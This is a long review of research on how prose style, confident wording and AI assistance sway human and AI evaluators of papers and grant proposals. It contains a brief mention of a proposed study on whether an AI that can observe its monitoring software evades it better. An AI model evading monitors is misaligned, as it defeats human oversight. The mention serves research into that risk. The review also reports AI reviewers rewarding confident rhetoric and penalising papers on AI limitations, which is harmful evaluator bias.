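Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, tested a question much like Oppenheimer's and found the opposite. He rewrote four passages from management journals to change how hard they were to read while keeping the content the same, then asked 32 faculty members to rate them. The faculty rated the harder passages higher for research competence. Armstrong also found a correlation of 0.7 between the prestige of management journals and how hard they were to read. He compared only ten journals, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and prestigious journals may simply publish harder material. He describes his results as modest support for the idea that harder writing makes research seem more competent.

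Eriksson connects his result to what Dan Sperber calls the "guru effect", in which people are impressed by what they don't understand. This cannot be the general rule, because Oppenheimer's students were not impressed by wording taken from a thesaurus. Comparing the experiments suggests when each reaction occurs.

| Experiment | What the researchers did to the text | Readers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
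| Oppenheimer | Replaced ordinary words with long ones | 71 students | Fell |
| Oppenheimer | Replaced long words with short ones | 85 students | Rose |
| Armstrong | Made the prose harder | 32 faculty | Rose |
| Eriksson | Added a meaningless equation | 200 people with postgraduate degrees | Rose, except among scientists |
| Väth and colleagues, online | Added irrelevant neuroscience | 430 people | Rose among non-experts |
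| Goldberg and colleagues | Added padding | 458 conference reviewers | Rose |

Expertise explains part of the pattern. People who knew enough mathematics or neuroscience to see that the addition was useless gave it no credit. But the NeurIPS evaluators were machine learning researchers judging reviews in their own field, and they still preferred the padded ones.

The difference between adding text and replacing it fits the results better. Readers can skip an added equation and still read the original sentences as easily as before, whereas long synonyms make the whole text harder. Evaluators who seem to reward obscurity may therefore mostly be rewarding extra material that looks like content. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people prefer longer explanations, and ones that attach an empty label to the thing explained. *Deconstructing the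 Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a follow-up with 322 people by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying, as did length. Only Armstrong found that harder prose raised ratings by itself, in a study with 32 readers.

Readers' judgments probably also depend on what they blame for the difficulty. A student who sees a pompous synonym knows that a plain word would have worked and blames the writer, whereas someone who doesn't know mathematics can't tell whether an equation is necessary and may blame themselves. Oppenheimer suggests that specialists find their own jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider, which might explain how Armstrong's faculty members responded.

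This suggests that the grantmaker reading the mathematical proposal will probably rate it higher for an equation she can skip, but lower if she must follow the mathematics to understand the plan. An experimenter could test this by adding an irrelevant equation to some proposals, adding an equally long and irrelevant plain sentence to others, and rewriting a third group in harder prose.

### AI reviewers

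Experiments on AI reviewers can be much larger. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and had the AI model Claude Opus 5 rewrite each in several styles. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native academic English. The two were both grammatical and differed mainly in their range of vocabulary and sentence structure. Another pair stated the same findings, one confidently and the other cautiously. Six AI models then reviewed each version separately, giving an overall rating from 1 to 10 and scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity.

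Native-sounding English raised clarity scores from four of the six models but did not change overall ratings. The models were able to penalise non-native style, because when the researchers told them to give weight to style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. People may penalise non-native style more readily. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues that found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English sounds non-native.

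Confident wording raised soundness, significance and evidence scores from all six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher overall for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the weakest preference, 36% to 27%. At the acceptance threshold the researchers chose, Claude would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident form and 2.8% only in their cautious form.

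Changes in wording affected legibility and persuasiveness separately. Four models found papers clearer in native-sounding English but did not rate them higher overall. Confident wording raised the overall ratings from Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no significant change in clarity.

| AI reviewer | Original paper | Confident version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
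| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but the reviewers' average ratings seem to show a penalty for caution more than a reward for confidence. Every model scored the cautious version below the original, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident version significantly above it. The comparison with the originals is imperfect because the rewriting instructions also removed references to appendices, which may have made the rewrites look less thorough.

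Further tests on three of the models support the same conclusion. All three gave the confident versions lower scores when hedges such as "may" and "likely" were added. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, and adding them to the cautious versions lowered scores further. The cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals.

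Hedging can also change a paper's content, because "may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy". A reviewer who scores the hedged version lower might therefore be responding to the weaker claim rather than the wording. The rewriting instructions said to keep each claim's strength, but the cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automated check of factual consistency, while the confident ones scored 0.965. Still, the numbers, tables and equations were meant to stay the same, and a careful reviewer would have judged the evidence from those.

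All six models preferred the confident version among both rejected and accepted papers, although one of these twelve preferences was too weak to rule out chance. This suggests that the models reward the confident wording itself, not just the clearer view it gives of a paper's merits. However, a conference's decision is only a rough measure of quality.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI model polish human-written ICLR papers paragraph by paragraph, keeping the reported results. Rewriting 40% of the text raised the average score from an AI reviewer from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance in their simulation. Some of that gain may be deserved, since polishing can improve an explanation.

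They also had an AI system write whole papers, predicting the results instead of running the experiments. Three AI reviewers scored these papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average than human papers on the same topics. For the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written paper, human judges who didn't know who wrote each paper chose the human one 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33%. Picking the most extreme pairs made some disagreement likely, but papers without real experiments still did strikingly well.

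Li and colleagues paired each paper about what models get wrong, such as a bias audit or a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), with one that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Rewording did not help those that kept failing, whose average score from GPT-5.5 fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five rounds of revision guided by AI reviews. The paired comparison varies the subject rather than the wording, so other differences between the papers could explain the gap. If the subject does cause the gap, AI reviewers would put much of AI safety research at a disadvantage however clearly it was written.

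### From ratings to decisions

In all the experiments on people, no decision depended on the ratings. Eriksson paid his readers 50 cents for about five minutes' work. Goldberg and colleagues used volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and suggest that people might take more care when their evaluations have consequences. But real reviewers are often in a hurry, and Oppenheimer mentions unpublished work in which people short of time corrected for an irrelevant source of difficulty only when it was very obvious.

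Most of the texts were also short. Reading an abstract once and scoring it is much more like the first stage of a grant round than a full review followed by a panel meeting, where a colleague might point out that the equation means nothing.

A small shift in ratings can matter a great deal when few people win. If ratings follow a bell curve, the effect of padding at NeurIPS is about half a standard deviation. If the conference gave awards to the top tenth of reviews based on one such rating each, padding would raise a typical review's chance of an award from 10% to about 22%, as long as the other reviewers didn't pad theirs. If every reviewer padded, none would gain an advantage, and authors would have three times as much to read.

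The experiment resembles actual conference reviewing more closely for AI reviewers, because a conference could use the same models with similar instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident versions under every neutral wording of the instructions that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried. They could not observe how much weight a human area chair would give to the AI's review.

These experiments also cannot show whether evaluators give wording too much weight, because that depends on how wording and quality are related when authors choose their own words. Oppenheimer cites a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words had higher exam grades. A reader who penalised long words in those students' essays would have marked down the better students. Researchers can repeat the experiments on reward models with altered pairs of answers, but they need records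 such as ICLR's acceptance decisions to learn how clarity and merit are related among real papers.

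## Records of grant and publication decisions

Records of real grant rounds and conferences show how authors' own choice of wording correlates with success, but the effect of good prose is hard to separate from that of good science.

### AI-assisted proposals at two US agencies

Researchers rarely see rejected proposals, because funders keep them confidential. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained them from two large US research universities. Their data included about 1,600 submissions to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025. They also used the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards.

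To estimate how much AI had contributed to each abstract, they took 6,000 NSF abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then write it out again in full, and did the same for NIH. This told them how often each word appears in human sentences and in AI sentences. In the NIH abstracts, "delve" and "pivotal" were typical of the AI versions, and "work" and "identify" of the originals. Let P(x) be the probability of a sentence x under the human word frequencies and Q(x) its probability under the AI ones. The estimate for an abstract is the value of α, between 0 and 1, that makes its sentences most probable under the mixture

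(1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x)

The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts from then on fall into two groups, with α near zero in one and around 10–15% in the other.

Such estimates depend on which models people use. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 funded abstracts for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, these became 52% more frequent at NSF, 27% more frequent at NIH and 54% more frequent at UK Research and Innovation. By 2026 their frequency had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UK Research and Innovation but was still rising at NIH. Naser cannot tell whether applicants were using AI less, or whether newer models and wary authors were avoiding these words.

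Qian and colleagues then compared each investigator's proposals with others by the same person, controlling for field, year and amount of money. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between investigators, such as talent or reputation. The table compares an abstract at the 25th percentile of AI involvement with one at the 75th.

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding, at the two universities | No detectable change | About 4 percentage points higher |
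| Distinctiveness of awards, ranked from 0 to 100 | About 5 points lower | About 4 points lower |
| Publications from awards | No detectable change | About 5% more |
| Publications among the most-cited 5% in their field | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The NSF sample is too small to establish whether NSF reviewers treat AI-assisted proposals differently from NIH reviewers. The regression coefficient for funding success is 0.19 at NIH and 0.02 at NSF, but the 95% interval for NSF runs from about −0.16 to 0.21, so the NSF data are compatible with an effect as large as NIH's.

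The NIH result also appears only when each investigator's proposals are compared with one another. When proposals are compared without regard to who wrote them, the coefficient falls to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. This may be because the investigators who rely most on AI tend to do worse for other reasons, which would hide a benefit. The within-investigator comparison includes only people with more than one proposal, about 60% of the NIH investigators.

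Qian and colleagues measured distinctiveness by using software to convert each abstract into a list of numbers representing its content. They then calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the results within each year. In all four sets, abstracts with more AI involvement tended to be less distinctive.

The AI-assisted proposals do seem to contain more conventional ideas, and their drop in distinctiveness probably isn't just a result of AI making everyone's prose sound alike. The researchers applied the same measure to AI rewrites of the 2021 abstracts, which kept the ideas and changed the wording, and on average the rewrites were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. However, when the researchers rebuilt their detector with Google's Gemini in place of GPT-3.5, the link between AI use and distinctiveness was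 no longer significant. They suspect that the Gemini version fits the period badly, because most applicants were using ChatGPT.

Even if the ideas are more conventional, AI may not be the cause. An investigator might let a model draft the proposal for a safe follow-up project and write the riskier one herself. If NIH panels like safe follow-ups, this habit would also explain the link with funding. It could explain the extra publications too, since such projects yield papers quickly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may choose when to use AI in this way, and they describe all their results as correlations.

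The publication results cover only the first year or two after an award. For the most-cited 5% of papers, the NIH estimate was also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It is too early to conclude that AI-assisted projects produce only minor papers.

Simple wording can't be the reason for the NIH result, because a standard readability formula rated abstracts with more AI involvement as harder to read. If legibility played a part, it was more plausibly through familiarity. A reviewer can quickly follow a proposal that resembles what her panel funded last year, even if the sentences are long. Qian and colleagues did not test this. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Qian worries that AI may help individual applicants while their ideas converge. If familiar proposals win more often, and models learn from past winners, the two tendencies would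 reinforce each other.

In an older study, David Markowitz analysed 7.4 million words of NSF award abstracts from 2010 to 2018. He summarises the results in The Conversation's *Is there a financial relationship to what or how people communicate?*. Awards were larger when abstracts used fewer common words, even though NSF asks for plain writing. They were also larger when abstracts expressed more certainty, and when they read like a story with many pronouns, which Markowitz counts as a simpler style. The results therefore don't consistently favour plain or difficult writing.

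Each extra word was associated with another $372 in funding, up to 681 words. The extra words probably didn't cause the larger awards, since larger projects take longer to describe. Markowitz studied only projects that had been funded, so his figures can't show whether length affected a proposal's chance of winning funding.

### Novel ideas and expert reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that the reviewers closest to a topic were the harshest judges of it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers mark down whatever they can't easily follow. They helped a US medical school run a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, with $2,500 for each of the 12 winners and a second round worth $1 million in grants. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 anonymous proposals, randomly chosen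 from a total of 150, on a scale of 1 to 10.

Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Reviewers whose own publications were furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. Because the assignment was random, distance from the topic must have caused the difference. The researchers think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking.

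A reviewer who understands a proposal better may like it less, so approval may be a poor sign of legibility. But the study doesn't show that generalist grantmakers are generous to work they can't follow, because everyone in it was an accomplished medical researcher. Even those who had never worked on the disease could probably understand a six-page proposal about it.

Highly novel proposals scored worse. To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian assign subject keywords to each proposal, then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell among the most novel fifth. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the applicants' publication records and proposal features such as length.

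Nobody can assign novelty at random, so Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that the most novel ideas were less promising on average. They favour another explanation, that reviewers misjudge ideas outside the established way of thinking. Reviewers close to the topic and far from it penalised novelty about equally, so knowing the field doesn't seem to prevent this mistake, if it is one.

### Whether scores predict results

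A funder's ranking is useful only if highly ranked projects turn out better. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 concluded that they do. Among grants in the same field and year whose investigators had similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more negative conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, where 0 is best, because NIH now rarely funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

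These findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, a score one percentile point worse went with about 10 fewer citations, so two grants 10 points apart differed by nearly 100 on average. But the typical error in predicting a single grant's citations was about 600. Choosing by score can therefore improve the average result across thousands of grants, even though the scores are almost useless for choosing between two of them. The average difference may also be overstated, because Fang and colleagues didn't adjust for the year, and recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations per paper.

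Neither analysis includes rejected proposals, so neither shows how well panels separate fundable proposals from hopeless ones, though Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can recognise serious flaws. Citations are also a poor test of whether panels overvalue clarity, because scientists may cite papers partly for being easy to follow. A panel that favoured clear writers would then appear to have predicted merit.

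### Complex writing in manuscripts

Many authors post their manuscripts online before peer review, so researchers can study papers that journals later rejected. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million such preprints from three large archives that cover most of the natural and social sciences. They flagged AI-assisted abstracts with a detector much like the one for grants, and measured how complex the writing was with the same readability formula:

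complexity = 1.015·(words per sentence) + 84.6·(syllables per word) − 206.835

Adding an average of a tenth of a syllable per word raises this score as much as adding eight words to every sentence. The formula is only a rough guide to legibility because long words can be familiar. "Regularization" has six syllables, but machine learning reviewers read it every day.

Kusumegi and colleagues examined whether preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex preprints were more likely to have done so if they showed no sign of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and again when they counted promotional words instead of measuring complexity.

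They conclude that complex writing used to be an imperfect sign of careful research, and that AI has made it too easy to produce to serve as one, much as in Spence's model. But they measure merit by publication, which is itself an evaluator's decision, so the result for unassisted papers could mean only that difficult prose impresses reviewers. The result for assisted papers makes this less likely, because such reviewers should be impressed by difficult prose whether or not AI helped write it.

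Reviewers might also recognise AI writing and hold it against a paper. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, so among them, complexity may partly reflect how much of the text the AI wrote. Authors with weak results may also rely more on AI. In either case, complex wording would be associated with rejection even if the complexity itself didn't influence reviewers.

Authors who started using AI later posted between 36% and 60% more manuscripts, depending on the archive, than similar authors who did not. If the number of reviewers doesn't grow as fast, they will have less time for each paper just as its prose becomes harder to learn from.

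In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Up to 2023, the last year whose deadline came before ChatGPT's release, papers that were easier to read were slightly more likely to be accepted. In 2024 and 2025 the relationship reversed and became stronger. Accepted papers in those years tended to combine a more difficult, professional style with short sentences.

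The earlier papers count against the idea that complex writing was a general sign of merit before AI, because they predate ChatGPT and ICLR still slightly favoured the easier ones to read. The later papers fit the idea better, since most showed little sign of AI assistance, although Jung and colleagues did not analyse assisted and unassisted papers separately. These are simple correlations from a conference that grew about seventeenfold over the period, so its topics, authors and reviewers all changed along with the writing tools. The link between readable prose and acceptance seems weak and unstable, and the pattern from 2019 was a poor guide by 2025.

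Jung and colleagues also found that ICLR accepted 44% of papers that came with code, data or other supporting material, and 33% of those without. Reviewers may trust work more when they could check it, even if they never run the code. The gap may also arise because teams who finish early enough to tidy up their code have done better research.

### Reviews written with AI

The wording of papers and reviews suggests that reviewers have adopted AI faster than authors. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) applied the same kind of detector to more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference. At ICLR 2025, 27% of reviews contained substantial AI text, compared with 3% of papers.

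Sharma and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI-aided reviews favoured AI-aided papers when they compared aided and unaided reviews of the same paper. On ICLR's ten-point scale, aided reviews rated AI-aided papers 0.34 points higher than unaided reviews did, and other papers 0.24 points higher, a gap that chance could explain. When reviews were not matched by paper, the differences were 0.63 and 0.25, which made aided reviews appear to favour AI-aided papers.

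Paper quality explains most of the rest. For each paper, the researchers set aside one unaided review as a rough measure of quality and compared the others. When that review's score was 3 or lower, AI-aided reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining unaided ones. For stronger papers, the scores were almost the same. AI-aided papers were nearly three times as common among the weakest submissions as among the strongest, so they gained the most from the leniency of AI-aided reviews toward weak papers.

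This is the worst place for a conference to be lenient, because it raises the false positive rate without helping good papers. But AI may not be the cause of the leniency. Reviewers who use AI may be busier or more generous than their colleagues, and comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't remove those differences.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, review papers by itself to separate the model's judgment from that of its users. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7 whatever their quality. The AI-aided reviews at ICLR distinguished weak papers from strong ones much better, so the reviewers evidently still supplied a good deal of judgment. Newer models may do better alone.

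Area chairs also used AI, in up to 49% of the summaries that accompanied ICLR's 2025 decisions. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the chair's summary was AI-aided. The chairs can't just have been copying the model's verdict, because when GPT-4o wrote its own summaries for 230 papers, it recommended accepting 19% of them, while the conference had accepted 47%.

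### Chance and partial lotteries

Reviewers often disagree, whether or not they use AI. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 found disagreement on 26%.

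Grant reviewers seem no more consistent. In the medical school competition, differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores, or about 20% after correcting for chance. Suppose two panels each gave every proposal to three such reviewers and funded the top quarter. If the scores followed a bell curve, the panels would agree on only about 45% of the winners.

Disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees doesn't alone show that presentation matters. Their agreement doesn't show that they judged merit either, since a shared preference for fluent writing would also make them agree more often. But inconsistent reviewing does change which papers benefit from polish. If reviewers were perfectly reliable, a small bonus for style would decide only the cases that were already close on merit. When they are unreliable, many weak papers also end up near the threshold by chance,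 and a little polish can get some of them accepted.

Based on the NIH data, Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of proposals and that the agency then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programmes. *Research Funding*, an essay arguing for a modified lottery, cites two earlier studies of NIH grants, with about 400 and 1,492 applications, that also found scores to be poor predictors. A lottery would save reviewers the work of ranking proposals they can barely tell apart, and applicants would gain nothing by polishing a proposal that was already good enough to enter the draw.

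The same data can also support ranking. Grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, so a lottery among the whole top 20% would discard some useful information. An agency could avoid this by funding the top-scoring applications directly and using a lottery for those below. The case for a lottery also relies on citations, which may miss some of what reviewers can see.

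A lottery is also an imprecise remedy for a bias towards clarity, because it weakens selection for quality too. In the worked model with b = 1 and r = 0, funding the top tenth selects proposals that are 1.01 standard deviations better than average and 1.01 clearer. If the evaluator instead draws half of the top fifth at random, both figures fall by a fifth, to 0.81. The real loss of quality would be smaller if scores within the top fifth are as uninformative as Fang and colleagues believe. But the proposal built on unfamiliar mathematics may never enter the draw, because its reviewers have to understand it well enough to put it in the top fifth.

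Funders could also change how they combine scores. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that agencies typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer. Conference chairs already depart from the average sometimes. Jung and colleagues found that, among ICLR papers with average scores below 5, reviewers disagreed more about the accepted papers than about the rejected ones, which suggests that one or two enthusiasts can get a paper accepted despite a low average. A funder could formalise this by letting each reviewer champion one proposal whatever the others think. That would help unusual ideas that only one specialist understands, but also mistaken ideas that have convinced only one reviewer.

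## Expert judgments of research ideas, compared with later results

The NIH scores, which barely predicted any one grant's citations, came from reviewers who had to guess how unfinished research would turn out. Citations are a doubtful measure of merit, so a better test is to have someone carry out ideas that experts have already rated. Asking other experts whether they agree is much easier, but it can only show whether the judgments are consistent.

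### Ten alignment researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the cheaper test on alignment research. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, and inferred questions that might have prompted them. It drafted 80 new proposals for each question, and mostly automated filters then kept three for each of 45 questions. One of the resulting 135 proposals was to study whether an AI system that can observe the software monitoring it, for instance by noticing delays, gets better at evading it.

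Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Each had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals alone, then an hour to discuss them with a partner and revise their scores. That is about ten minutes per proposal, far less than the hours that reviewers for UK research councils spend.

Baig and colleagues then took each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. People choosing at random would agree half the time.

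| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all first impressions to 68% for strongly confident judgments after discussion. But discussion didn't increase agreement overall, and the increase among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 65 to 76 comparisons. The evidence is stronger that strongly confident judgments made after discussion did better than chance, and that most of the other groups of judgments did not.

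If scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. The correlation in the medical school competition was about 0.20, which would produce agreement on 56% of pairs, so alignment researchers may be no less consistent than medical ones. The alignment researchers also had a harder task, because the filters had already removed more than 95% of the drafts and the rest were probably close in quality, like NIH applications in the top fifth. They would have agreed more if the pool had included some hopeless ideas.

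For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on 77% of them. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures cover only pairs in which at least one person saw a clear difference, so the original 53% is more relevant to a grantmaker deciding between two proposals near the funding threshold.

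### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. The most common cause, in 23% of cases, was that the researchers had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 5%, the researchers were uncertain how far a proposal had to answer its question. A mix of other reasons made up 19%.

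The remaining disagreements, nearly a quarter of the total, arose because researchers had trouble understanding the proposal. In 17% of all disagreements one researcher had misread it, and in 6% both found the text confusing. These were specialists who were paid for the work and had several minutes for each proposal. The true rate of misreading is probably higher, because two people who misread a proposal in the same way won't disagree about what it means. A grantmaker working alone also has no partner to correct her misreadings.

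These figures don't show that the researchers favoured proposals they could easily understand. Misreading a proposal can raise its score as easily as lower it, since the reader may imagine a better experiment than the one described. Claude had also polished every proposal, so they probably varied less in clarity than applications in a real grant round.

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement but not whether the researchers' judgments are correct. If every pair has a right answer and researchers make mistakes independently, 77% agreement would mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, because two such researchers would both be right on 76% of pairs and both wrong on 2%. But as with the NeurIPS committees, a shared preference could produce the same agreement with fewer right answers, and all ten researchers came from one fellowship and one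 research centre.

### AI judges of alignment proposals

Baig and colleagues also gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' answers 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. The 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed at random on so few pairs, the highest score would also have been about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. These gains are some sign of real ability, though both tests used the same pairs.

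Newer models have not done better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), Sarah Wang reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score well below 50% would mean a model consistently prefers something the researchers don't, but with 92 pairs, even a score in the low forties (percent) could be due to luck.

The researchers behind the 77% had talked to a partner, and Baig and colleagues kept only the answers that one of them felt sure about. When the researchers worked alone on unselected pairs, they barely agreed with one another. The gap between 60% and 77% therefore does not show that a model judges proposals worse than a typical researcher does.

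Some models changed their estimate of which proposal would win by up to 25 percentage points when the two appeared in the opposite order. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question above it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Their stated reasons were based mainly on this 42% of the time when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question, where guessing would have got half. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points.

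Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but any hurried evaluator could plausibly make the same error. A reader can quickly tell whether a proposal addresses the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the experiment would teach anyone something. The models seem to have used the first judgment in place of the second.

Examples of the researchers' past choices helped some models but not others. According to the models' explanations, they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. That is a reasonable way to predict approval, but it would not help a funder predict which project would succeed.

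*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites other recent work with similar results. AI judges disagreed with experts about which ideas were novel, and in a study by Ho and colleagues, AI judges rated unsound ideas as sound. The second error matters more for safety research because it raises the false positive rate.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas higher. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out both human and AI ideas. The AI ideas then dropped more in rating than the human ones, so their early advantage narrowed, as Zhong and colleagues put it.

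In the worked model, carrying out an idea would reveal its quality and remove the parts of its score that came from legibility (b·l) and random error. The errors cancel when averaged over many ideas, so the average fall in score equals the average b·l, the part that came from the write-up. We would therefore expect a larger fall for AI ideas if AI models write proposals that are more appealing than their content deserves.

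The appeal may have little to do with legibility, however. An idea can sound original because experienced researchers already know it won't work and never write it down. A plan can also leave out a practical obstacle, such as a data set that doesn't exist, which reviewers won't notice until someone tries to run the experiment. The ratings after execution are also opinions, although the reviewers had results to look at.

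Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. For each paper, they retrieved the five most similar proposals, and an AI judge recorded whether any of them shared the paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan.

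Rarer matches count for more: a match on an element has a weight of −log₂(p), where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that element. In research on machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach, so a shared problem has a weight of 1.8 and a shared approach 4.6. On this measure, the AI proposals averaged 18% of the level that the human papers reached with one another.

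The proposals came closest to the human papers on problems and motivations, and furthest from them on approaches and plans. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a topic in machine learning systems, its proposals matched 1.8% of the papers on the problem but only 0.04% on the research plan. The corresponding figures among the human papers are 28% and 7%. In one example, a human paper and two AI proposals address the same delay in running large models. The paper and one proposal retrain part of the model to avoid the delay, while the other proposal leaves the model unchanged and adds software to predict what the model will need next.

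How closely a proposal matches human ideas does not show whether it is good. A proposal with a low match may describe a good idea that nobody has tried, and Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers.

Those ratings came from a blind review in which eleven experienced reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026. Each proposal and paper received two reviews. Besides answering the usual questions for a machine learning conference, the reviewers judged whether the work was feasible and how likely it was to succeed.

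| Rating, from 0 to 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Gap | DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 | 63.5 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 | 51.0 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 | 61.7 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 | 46.9 |

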